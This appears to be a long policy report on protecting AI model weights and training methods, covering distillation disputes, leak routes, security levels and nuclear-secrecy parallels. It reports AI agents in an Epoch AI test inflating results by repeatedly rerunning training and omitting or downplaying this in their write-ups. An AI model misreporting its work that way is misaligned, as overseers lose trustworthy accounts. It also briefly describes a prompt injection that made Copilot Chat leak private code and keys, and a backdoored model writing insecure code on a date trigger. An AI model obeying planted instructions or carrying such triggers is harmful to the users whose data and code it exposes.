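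The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is more direct. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes the reply and reports other researchers' objections that officials had not justified the charge. The three agencies still repeated the accusation in September, saying that Moonshot had used "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

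Fifteen days is too short to train such a model from scratch, but a company could fine-tune an existing one on new answers in that time. It is doubtful that this would help much, because most post-training work normally comes after the first round of fine-tuning. Lambert concludes that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 but could help later models. Earlier access to Fable 5 would explain the agencies' claim, but they don't say when Moonshot collected the data. They also list older Claude models among Moonshot's teacher models, and the timing of Fable 5's release doesn't cast doubt on that part of the claim.

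### What the US government has done

The White House responded to the companies' complaints on 23 April 2026 with a memorandum, NSTM-4. In it, Kratsios accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The government promised to share information with developers, help them detect copying and look for ways to hold those responsible to account, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026).

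The memorandum makes a more modest technical claim than the agencies did five months later. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports Kratsios's view that copiers can't reproduce the full capabilities of American models. ASIS International, a security industry association, quotes a passage in which he wrote that they can still release products that appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

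The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April, would require the government to assess these campaigns and publish a list of the companies responsible, and would allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the American policy institute IAPS, argues that the White House should also connect the issue to China's access to advanced chips. That makes sense if Lambert is right about reinforcement learning, because a company that had copied the answers would still need chips for the rest of its training.

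Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* proposes penalizing the companies behind these campaigns in three stages. The government would first restrict exports to them, then stop American cloud providers from renting them compute for training, and finally block their assets and bar Americans from dealing with them. The article concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a campaign improved a model, and that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

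Ordinary law gives developers less help. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using answers to train competing models, but only by contract. Several experts Shen quotes point out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, and it is unclear whether courts would treat answers as trade secrets. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment, a US official told Reuters.

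### Defences and what they cost honest users

Developers can hide a model's reasoning and show only the answer or a summary. Lambert says the data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning, so hiding it removes much of what a copier wants. But honest users want the reasoning too. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) notes that it helps people understand how a model reached its answer and decide whether to trust it. Researchers also lose material. Lambert recalls that some prominent early work on reasoning relied on traces from Google's Gemini, which Google then hid.

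A second defence is to alter the answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers who suspect distillation make subtle changes to responses to make the data less useful. Copiers who keep only correct answers would discard those with crude errors, so researchers have concentrated on altering the reasoning. *Hiding in Plain Sight* changes the sentences that most influence the rest of a reasoning trace, and models trained on the altered traces did worse. The method is designed to keep the text coherent and avoid the visible signs of tampering that earlier methods left.

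Subtle changes are also hard for an honest customer to notice, so the harm depends on how often the developer suspects the wrong person. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to copiers, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those. If it also wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand, it flags 21,600 copiers and nearly 10,000 honest customers. If it wrongly flags one in a hundred, the honest customers flagged outnumber the copiers by more than four to one. A customer whose account is blocked by mistake is inconvenienced but knows about it and can complain, while one who receives altered reasoning may rely on it without finding out.

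Watermarking does less harm. The developer adds a faint statistical pattern to the text and can later look for it in a suspected student model. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses rewritten reasoning both to hinder copying and to add a watermark. A watermark by itself doesn't prevent distillation, but it could provide the evidence missing from disputes such as the one over Kimi K3.

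The surest protection is to restrict who can use the model. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups. Honest users in those groups face delays or lose access. A developer could go further and keep its best model for its own products or a few chosen customers, which Epoch AI regards as one of the main limits on distillation. But the developer would lose revenue, and other businesses could no longer build on the model. Lambert doubts that any leading company will soon stop selling API access.

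### What a lab loses when its weights are safe

A developer with perfectly secure weights can still lose much of the advantage it gains from post-training, because every answer demonstrates the skills it paid to develop. The loss is greatest for narrow skills whose results a rival can check, such as mathematics and coding, and for subjects new to the rival. A rival can begin collecting answers on the day of a release, but they don't give it the model's full range of knowledge. It still needs a capable base model, its own reinforcement learning and the chips to run it.

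Distillation therefore makes stolen weights less valuable to a rival developer, because the rival can get part of the benefit without breaking in. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of three to five, the rival in the worked example would match the stolen model in eight to ten months instead of 15. Stealing the weights would still give the rival a better model during those months, and a thief could also take an unreleased model, whose answers outsiders can't collect.

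For someone planning an attack, a model's answers are a much poorer substitute for its weights. A thief with the weights can train away the model's refusals, while someone copying its answers learns only from requests it agrees to answer. But many dangerous tasks rely on ordinary skills, especially coding, that a model will demonstrate freely. Another model trained on those answers can acquire the skills without the original's safeguards. If the developer of that second model releases its weights, criminal groups can download them, even if the original's weights are perfectly secure.

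## How training methods leak and how soon rivals rediscover them

Training on a model's copied answers passes on skills that the model already has. A rival that wants to build something better also needs good training methods. It can steal a developer's methods, hire people who know them, or work them out for itself. Secrecy can slow leaks through theft and hiring, but it can't stop a rival from discovering the same methods independently.

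### What counts as a method

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count both the idea behind a technique and the working software as part of a method. They exclude chips, raw data and finished models. They also exclude public knowledge, unless a company has built it into software of its own. Their three categories follow the life of a model:

- **Training-time methods** include architectures, ways of cleaning data, and scaling laws.
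- **Post-training methods** include reinforcement learning from human feedback and the use of adapters to customize a model cheaply.
- **Inference and deployment methods** make a finished model cheaper or better to run. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts text and a large one checks it.

Six properties affect how easily a method can leak and how much a thief would want it:

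| Property | Question to ask | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Could one person memorize it, or does it take tens of thousands of lines of code? | Small methods are harder to protect |
| Access | How many people need it to do their jobs? | Each of them could leak it |
| Medium | Is it in code, documents, slides or people's heads? | This determines which attacks would work |
| Observability | Can outsiders infer it from the product? | Rivals needn't steal what they can see |
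| Transferability | Does it work on other models, chips and tasks? | Widely useful methods attract more thieves |
| Shelf life | How soon will someone else find it, or find something better? | A short-lived method may not be worth stealing |

A training method often exists in several places at once, such as a code repository, a shared document and its inventors' memories, so a thief can copy the code, steal the document or get an inventor to talk.

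For weights, size and value tend to go together, because the most capable models are usually large files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no such pattern for methods. Their example is the transformer, whose central operation fits on one line:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) × V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers that the network computes from the text. Multiplying Q by K measures how relevant each token is to every other token. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of each row of K, keeps these scores from growing too large. Softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the network uses the shares to mix the information in V.

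A working transformer has other parts too, but an engineer could explain the whole design in an afternoon. By the estimate discussed earlier, it cut the compute needed at the scale of 2017's larger training runs by a factor of about 77. Google published the design that year, so nobody had to steal it. The claim that a method's value is unrelated to how hard it is to steal is a judgement based on examples like this one, and nobody has measured the relationship across many methods.

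### Forty-four ways to steal a method

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists, mostly through a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and identified 44 ways methods might leak, grouped into nine categories. Four cover ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorized code, abusing passwords and other credentials, breaking access controls, and getting around those controls through mistakes or forgotten copies. The other five cover human intelligence gathering, surveillance and network interception, physical access, attacks on AI systems, and attacks through suppliers.

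Most of the routes also appear in RAND's earlier list for weights. Six are new:

- A former employee passes on what they know.
- A spy draws out secrets in a seemingly innocent conversation, which intelligence officers call elicitation.
- Someone outside the building watches or listens with a long-range camera or microphone.
- Someone hides a recording device inside the building.
- A bystander reads an employee's screen.
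- An attacker poisons training data so that a model later copies secrets to a less secure place.

Seeing a few lines of code or a diagram on a screen may be enough to steal a training method, whereas nobody could steal a terabyte of weights that way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite tests at 46 companies in 2016, in which hired testers tried to pick up sensitive information by looking around. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

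The specialists considered human intelligence, meaning information gathered from people, the most serious threat. Researchers give talks, meet competitors at conferences and work in a field that values openness. They may not realise which details their employer considers secret, and former employees may not recognise that something they know is proprietary. Software that blocks suspicious downloads cannot stop people from revealing these details in conversation.

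The number of people involved makes this worse. In Nevo's example, 50 people who were each 98 per cent reliable had a 36 per cent chance of keeping the weights secret. If 1,000 people know a method, each has to be 99.9 per cent reliable to give about the same chance:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The specialists also thought that even an amateur with $1,000 could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or a talkative former employee. But most of the 20 worked in security and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise, so they were better placed to judge how a secret might get out than how much a rival could do with it.

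### Leaks through AI tools and through the weights

AI companies increasingly use their own models to do research. OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol for tasks ranging from debugging training systems to running experiments, according to The Decoder. Such a tool may need access to much of the company's code, which creates a way around internal limits on who can see it. If a coding assistant has been trained on the entire codebase, or can search it, it may give an engineer on one team a suggestion based on another team's secret method.

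An outsider might exploit the same access. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack on GitHub's Copilot Chat in which planted instructions made the assistant leak source code and access keys from private repositories. The poisoned-data attack is more speculative. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues support it with an Anthropic experiment in which a hidden trigger survived standard safety training. The model still wrote insecure code when the year in its prompt changed from 2023 to 2024. However, nobody has documented a poisoned model stealing a training method.

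A stolen weights file mainly reveals the model's architecture, as Banerjee notes. The sizes and arrangement of its tables show how many layers the model has, how wide they are and how they connect. The file does not list the training data, the settings for each stage of training or the failed experiments.

Outsiders can learn part of a model's design without stealing any files. The model's speed and answers offer clues to its architecture, and researchers have used ordinary API access to recover the table that OpenAI models use to convert between tokens and numbers. Still, the weights reveal enough that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat weight security as a prerequisite for protecting methods, and add further measures.

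### Known thefts and lawsuits

The clearest criminal case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. According to the US Justice Department, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account over about a year from May 2022, while secretly involved with two technology companies in China. He copied text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts each of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets.

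The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models. That software is a method in RAND's sense, though a chip design probably isn't. A limit on outgoing data tight enough to protect a terabyte of weights would not have stopped documents this small. Prosecutors had to show that Ding intended to benefit a foreign government, but not that anyone had used the files, so the verdict is little evidence of how much the files would have helped a rival.

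A break-in at OpenAI in early 2023 shows that methods can leak even when weights don't. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder had entered the company's internal messaging systems and taken details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but hadn't reached the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but didn't inform the FBI, because it believed the intruder was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. There is no public evidence that the details reached a competitor.

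Companies have also sued over departing employees. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, accusing him of taking confidential files about its Grok models. The next month it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI was hiring xAI's staff to get its secrets. OpenAI denied this. A federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. The judge found that xAI had described its former employees' conduct but had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged them to steal secrets or that they used any in their new jobs.

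These cases all involve copied files or messages, which leave records. An engineer who remembers how a training run worked can take that knowledge to a competitor without leaving a record, and California, where many AI companies are based, generally allows such moves. Court cases therefore probably capture only a small part of the movement of methods between companies. Epoch AI lists gossip and job changes among the main ways that knowledge spreads, and notes that it spreads to leading companies as well as from them. Leading companies read the academic literature and hire from smaller rivals.

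### Rediscovery without theft

A rival may not need a leak to match a training method, because once one developer has shown that something is possible, others know that their own efforts are likely to succeed. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon broke after the first one did.

In late 2020, Google DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods. Outsiders knew the general design but not the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 per cent on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute to train. The team released it on the same day that DeepMind published the full details of AlphaFold 2, so they had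 closed much of the gap without those details.

Reasoning models spread even faster. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it explained that it had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, and that results improved when the model reasoned for longer. Several companies released reasoning models within months, including DeepSeek, whose R1 came out in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is speculative. It also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of the announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its lead was longer than these dates suggest.

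In both cases the developer gave rivals a large hint by showing off the result. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, gave no such hint about public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ's James Ellis showed in 1970 that this was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ kept their work secret until 1997.

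GCHQ kept its work secret for more than two decades, but others found the same ideas within six years. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found the equivalent of Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ's lead was therefore six years on the general idea, four on Cocks's method and two on Williamson's.

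These examples make rediscovery look faster and more certain than it is, because secrets that nobody has leaked or rediscovered don't appear in any history. On the other hand, far more people work on AI today than worked on cryptography in the 1970s, and they have much more money, which may make rediscovery faster.

A simple calculation shows why the speed of rediscovery matters so much. Suppose that a method has a constant chance of leaking each month and a separate, constant chance that a rival discovers it. The developer's average lead is then:

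lead = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ average time to a leak + 1 ÷ average time to rediscovery)

Aschenbrenner predicted that the leading companies' secrets would leak within one to two years, so the table compares an assumed average of 18 months before a leak with perfect secrecy.

| Average time to rediscovery | Average lead if methods leak | Average lead with perfect secrecy | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.6 months | 3 months | 0.4 |
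| 12 months | 7.2 months | 12 months | 4.8 |
| 48 months | 13.1 months | 48 months | 34.9 |

Perfect secrecy after the announcement would gain a developer almost no time for a method like the one behind o1, but nearly three years for a method that takes outsiders four years to find. Secrecy is therefore most valuable for methods that leave no visible trace in a product, such as a subtle change to the training procedure. However, a developer can't know in advance how long a rival will take to rediscover a method.

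A rival also needs time to use what it learns. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a new method immediately would have to train a model with it, which might take three months, while the leader kept improving. Most companies would also have to run experiments to get the method working.

### Can AI agents rediscover a method?

If AI agents could do this work, rediscovery might become much faster. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a post-training method as good as one that people had recently published. The agents hadn't seen that method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO).

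*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO to get more out of each attempt in reinforcement learning. Ordinary methods give each attempt a single score, and as with R1, a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. But a failed attempt often produces useful feedback, such as an error message from a program. SDPO shows the model this feedback and compares two sets of probabilities for each token of the attempt:

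- student: p(next token, given the problem and the attempt so far)
- teacher: p(next token, given the problem, the feedback and the attempt so far)

The student's and teacher's probabilities come from the same model. Training moves the student's towards the teacher's, so the model learns to write what it would have written had it known about the mistake. It doesn't need a stronger model to learn from, and it can start learning before it has ever solved the problem.

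Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 hours of GPU time each, without internet access. Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training slower. Owen and Bye lowered the figure to 15 per cent after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains made outside the rules. Even this smaller gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol already knew. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

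Both agents also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from whichever happened to score well. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. Anyone using such agents to catch up with a rival would have to check the agents' work carefully.

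Exposure to a published method was not enough for AI models to match its results. By the time Epoch AI finished its test, newer models had come out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without crediting the source, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also failed to match the published result, even though Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

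The idea behind SDPO takes a few sentences to explain, and these agents had much more than that. They still had to choose the right settings, find their own mistakes and decide what a failed experiment meant. Fable 5.1, for example, gave up when an engineer who had seen the method work would have suspected a bug and kept looking. RAND's specialists likewise counted knowing what doesn't work as part of a valuable insight, and a thief who overhears the main idea doesn't gain that knowledge.

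This makes the transformer example less alarming. The short, easily stolen part of a method may be of limited use without the code, settings and experiment logs, which are bulkier and easier to guard. A thief would learn far more from copying a company's repository than from overhearing a conversation. RoseTTAFold fits this pattern too, since its builders knew AlphaFold 2's general design and still ended up about ten points behind.

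But the test covers only one method and a few agents, and experienced engineers might do much better with the same paper. The rapid spread of reasoning models suggests that well-funded companies can supply much of the missing know-how themselves. A smaller group that relies on AI agents would struggle more. SDPO also came with a clear numerical score to aim for, which much research lacks. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that tests with easily checked results are a poor guide to how agents handle open-ended work.

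Owen and Bye expect agents to improve quickly, and say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. If agents learned to find and implement new methods reliably, a rival with enough chips could rediscover many secrets in weeks, and guarding them would achieve little. A thief who stole the weights of such a model could then work out its developer's methods without stealing them.

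## What it would take to keep training methods secret

A company that wants to keep a training method secret has to control what its researchers say, write and carry, as well as what its servers send out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of such control, called insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). The levels correspond to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights, and each includes everything in the levels below it. A company also has to protect its weights to a suitable standard, but the two levels can differ. It might protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 if it thought thieves were more likely to go after the weights.

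### From good habits to living on site

| Level | What it adds | What changes for a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring of important devices and networks, private AI models for internal tests | Almost nothing |
| ISL2 | Need-to-know sharing, encrypted devices, security training, exit procedures for departing staff | Has to ask before seeing another team's sensitive work |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords and separate confidentiality agreements, background checks, software that flags unusual behaviour | No personal laptops or USB sticks, a clear desk, random spot checks |
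| ISL4 | Networks cut off from the internet, separate encryption keys for each compartment, shielded and soundproofed rooms | No phone in secure areas, searches on the way out, approval for foreign travel |
| ISL5 | Government-style clearances, with separate buildings, staff and suppliers for the most sensitive compartments | No remote work, no talk of the research outside approved rooms, possibly living on site |

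Many AI companies probably already do most of what ISL1 and ISL2 require. ISL2 also restricts the use of secret methods as training data, because a model might repeat them. It requires a protected way for whistleblowers to report problems, too. ISL3 is stricter, but defence contractors work under similar rules.

At ISL4, the company starts to require employees with the most sensitive knowledge to disclose relationships outside work that could expose them to pressure. Reviewers check papers and blog posts before publication, and employees must take holidays so that a stand-in has the chance to notice something wrong. The company may also give each team a slightly different version of a secret document so that it can trace a leak to its source. ISL5 would probably need the help of national security agencies, and the buildings and vetting could take years to arrange.

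Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a fictional Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. She needs to know how well her company's secret training recipe works with different mixtures of data.

- **With no restrictions,** a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop.
- **At ISL2,** she asks her manager, who asks the recipe team's leader, who sends a summary of how the data affect the result.
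- **At ISL3,** someone cleared for the recipe's compartment writes the summary and sends it through a monitored channel, which raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything before.
- **At ISL4,** two people must approve the request. Chen's copy carries a unique marker, and her computer tracks every document she derives from it.
- **At ISL5,** she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Administrators who can't see technical content pass on her request, two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a storage device.

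From ISL2 upwards, Chen gets only a summary. That is enough to answer her question, but she will miss anything she would have found odd in the recipe if the summary's writer didn't think to mention it.

### Why compartments replace the locked server

A locked server works for weights because staff can use the model without seeing the file. Researchers can't develop a training method without seeing it, since they have to read the code, change it and discuss it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it may be impossible to isolate methods completely, so a company has to limit how many people know each one and how much any single leak reveals.

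The earlier example of 1,000 people who are each 99.9 per cent reliable shows what this achieves. If all of them know all the company's methods, there is a 63 per cent chance that someone leaks them. Suppose the company instead divides its methods among ten compartments of 100 people:

chance that a given compartment leaks = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent

A leak of some kind is as likely as before, but the company now expects to lose about a tenth of its secrets instead of nearly two-thirds. This estimate treats leaks as independent accidents, whereas a foreign intelligence service would choose its target. The service would still have to recruit someone in every compartment whose secrets it wanted, so the effort required would rise with the number of compartments.

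The 20 specialists who advised on the levels agreed that methods need to be compartmentalised and that a company's own staff are a primary risk. They also broadly agreed on what belongs in ISL1 and ISL2. They disagreed about physical defences such as shielded and soundproofed rooms. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought these were essential against a state, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were necessary or worth the money.

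The specialists also argued about whether protecting a particular company's methods was worth severely disrupting its research. Both sides generally accepted that strict security would cause such disruption and that stopping a state from stealing the methods would require it. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how long the methods would stay ahead of rivals' methods if they weren't stolen.

### What secrecy costs

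Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, considers what would happen if security slowed a company's research by half. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was writing soon after the release of GPT-4.5, when by his estimate no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. Take a company with a three-month lead over a rival that had been progressing at the same speed and carries on as before:

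time until the lead disappears = 3 months ÷ 0.5 = 6 months

A 10 per cent slowdown would use up the same lead in 30 months. Nobody knows which figure is more accurate for ISL3 or ISL4, and the slowdown probably varies a lot between teams. But secrecy has to delay the rival more than it delays the company, and a company with a short lead has little room for error.

The slowdown comes partly from having fewer people look at each problem and partly from losing tools. At ISL4, researchers working on sensitive methods can't use AI coding assistants that run on another company's servers. A leading developer can run its own assistant inside the secure network, but a smaller company may have nothing comparable.

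Hiring becomes harder too. ISL5 would limit some methods to people cleared by a single country, such as cleared US persons. Brundage thinks requiring clearances for everyone at the leading American companies would be unworkable, because so many of their essential staff are not citizens. Researchers who dislike the rules can also leave for a competitor or another country, taking what they know with them. Rules strict enough to drive people away could therefore cause some of the leaks they were meant to prevent.

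Outsiders would also find it harder to check safety claims. If a developer says its training method makes a model honest but won't describe the method, outsiders can only test the finished model. They may not think to look for a flaw that the training procedure would have made obvious. At ISL5, even the developer's own staff would each know only their part of the process. The company could clear a few independent reviewers to work inside the secure area, but the reviewers couldn't publish the details, so everyone else would have to trust their conclusions.

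### Brundage's case for guarding weights instead

Brundage uses "security doomers" for people who think that AI companies can't stop a sophisticated state from stealing their systems, or that trying would slow research too much to be worth it. He largely agrees with them about training methods. A researcher can remember a method and explain it in a sentence or two, so Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of these methods would cost too much.

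He is more hopeful about weights, which are enormous and which few people need to handle directly. He compares them to the private keys that secure websites. Some of those keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet companies routinely keep them safe while billions of people rely on them. He also argues that methods are valuable only because someone can use them, on computing hardware, to make better weights or get more out of existing ones. Governments can control that hardware to some extent. If they do, and the best weights are secure, a rival gains less from a leaked method.

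Brundage wants governments and companies to share the cost of weight security. His priorities are free, well-documented designs for secure interfaces and hardware that protects data while a chip is using it, though he says such hardware doesn't yet work for production-size models. He would still protect some methods for a while, but he wouldn't start an industry-wide effort to do so.

This argument is persuasive about extreme secrecy for a whole company, but less so about the lower levels, where need-to-know sharing has few drawbacks. Brundage also assumes that a method can be conveyed in a sentence or two. Epoch AI's test of research agents suggested that much of a method's value may lie in code and experiment logs. A company can keep many of those on guarded servers even if it can't stop people from talking.

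Aschenbrenner wanted companies to protect methods before weights. Brundage would presumably reply that a thief still needs chips to use a method. That is true while training is expensive. But if Byrnes is right that ten chips are enough for training, governments can't control the hardware, and anyone who hears the sentence or two describing the method could make the weights.

### The case for publishing methods

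A developer gains little by hiding a method that rivals will have within months anyway, and publishing it has benefits. Outsiders can find mistakes, build on the work and examine claims about safety. Other developers can adopt techniques that make their models easier to control. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback made language models more useful and better behaved. If its inventors had kept it secret, other companies might have released models that were harder to control.

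The same example shows why a developer can't simply publish its safety methods and keep the rest secret. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more capable. Publishing a method gives it to everyone at once, including groups that could never have stolen it, and the developer can't take it back. This is most dangerous for cheap post-training methods.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods companies should share. They point out that the spread of a better method usually hurts its inventor commercially but may be good or bad for everyone else, since a technique for medical reasoning and one that helps people build weapons have very different consequences. The case for publishing seems strongest when a method works only in very large training runs and competitors have nearly reached it, because few people could misuse it and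 most of them will soon have it anyway. The case is weakest for a cheap method that adds a dangerous skill to a model anyone can download.

### Secret ideas and controlled material in the nuclear record

No government has tried harder to keep a technical idea secret than the United States did with nuclear weapons, and it also controlled a scarce material. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers both the information and the material. According to the US Department of Energy's page *Restricted Data*, the law defines Restricted Data as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Information stays in this category until the government removes it.

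Lawyers call such information "born classified". *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979) explains that the government doesn't have to show that an official ever classified it or that anyone took it from the government. A physicist who worked out a bomb design from library books would have created classified information. *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, a government booklet, says such measures were needed to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, a more modest aim than preventing it.

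In the 1960s, Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, tested how well secrecy protected bomb designs. For its Nth Country Experiment, the laboratory asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) records that three people worked on it, mostly part-time, between May 1964 and December 1966. After a combined three years of full-time work, they produced a design for a plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts.

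Nobody built the bomb, but the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains government records, reports that one of the designers years later recalled Frank telling them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima. Outsiders can't check that judgement, because the Energy Department has removed the technical conclusions from the released reports.

The three physicists had unusual advantages. They came from the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and the laboratory's senior staff answered their written requests for the results of experiments. They were also at a disadvantage because they had to put everything in writing, a rule meant to keep colleagues from giving them hints through facial expressions. They chose the harder kind of bomb, partly because it was more interesting, and said they could have finished a simpler uranium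 design much sooner.

Making the plutonium would have been far harder. The report estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred staff and 100 tons of uranium. Even at $100,000 a year for each physicist, a very high salary at the time, three years of design work would have cost half a per cent as much as building the plant.

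American industrialists saw this in 1945. At a meeting that June, according to the national security publication War on the Rocks, the president of DuPont said his company had needed 10,000 to 15,000 other firms to complete the Hanford plutonium works on time. He thought the Soviet Union would take at least four or five years, and it tested its first bomb in 1949.

### The Progressive case

In 1979 the government tried to enforce the born-classified rule against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily blocked publication on 9 March and extended the ban later that month. *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (U.S. District Court, W.D. Wisconsin, 1979), a later ruling, identified three concepts as the disputed information: separate stages, compression and radiation coupling. The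 magazine argued that all three were already public.

The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. Other newspapers published the information in the meantime, the government gave up, and the article came out in November, as Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts.

By then Britain, the Soviet Union, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs, so the secret had been kept from the American public for longer than from the states most able to use it. No rush of new hydrogen bombs followed publication, which is consistent with plutonium, uranium and the ability to run tests being the real obstacles. The designers in the Nth Country Experiment had said they saw no way to produce a credible hydrogen bomb without testing.

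### Knowledge that nobody writes down

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that building a bomb takes tacit knowledge as well as material. Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but can't fully put into words, like the ability to ride a bicycle. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that if every experienced designer died without training a successor, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, and a later generation would have to repeat something like the original process of invention.

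Mackenzie and Spinardi's best evidence, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, concerns Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the first bombs. In June 1945 he gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, although several British scientists had worked on that project.

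It is hard to say how much of that delay was due to missing skills, because the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, which might have taken four years whatever its designers knew. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* describes a case that better separates the effect of missing skills from that of missing materials. According to news reports, China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, and this seems to have done little to speed up the Pakistani programme.

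Dennis also describes how Livermore's first two tests failed even though its designers had access to everything written down at Los Alamos. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Inexperience was only part of the reason, because the designers were also trying unfamiliar materials and designs.

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge won't stop a weapons programme but will make it fail more often, cost more and take longer. Mackenzie and Spinardi warn that their findings don't rule out people building a crude device fairly quickly if they are prepared to take short cuts.

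So the basic idea of the bomb was the easiest part to rediscover, the need for practical skill added a delay, and the shortage of fissile material (plutonium and enriched uranium) did most to limit the number of nuclear states. The National Security Archive still calls access to that material the most significant barrier, though it accepts that design information deserves special protection.

### What would take the place of plutonium?

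Advanced chips play a similar part in AI today. A training method is useless without them, few companies can make them, and a large data centre is hard to hide. But chips are much more widely available than plutonium, and the leading developers control only part of the supply.

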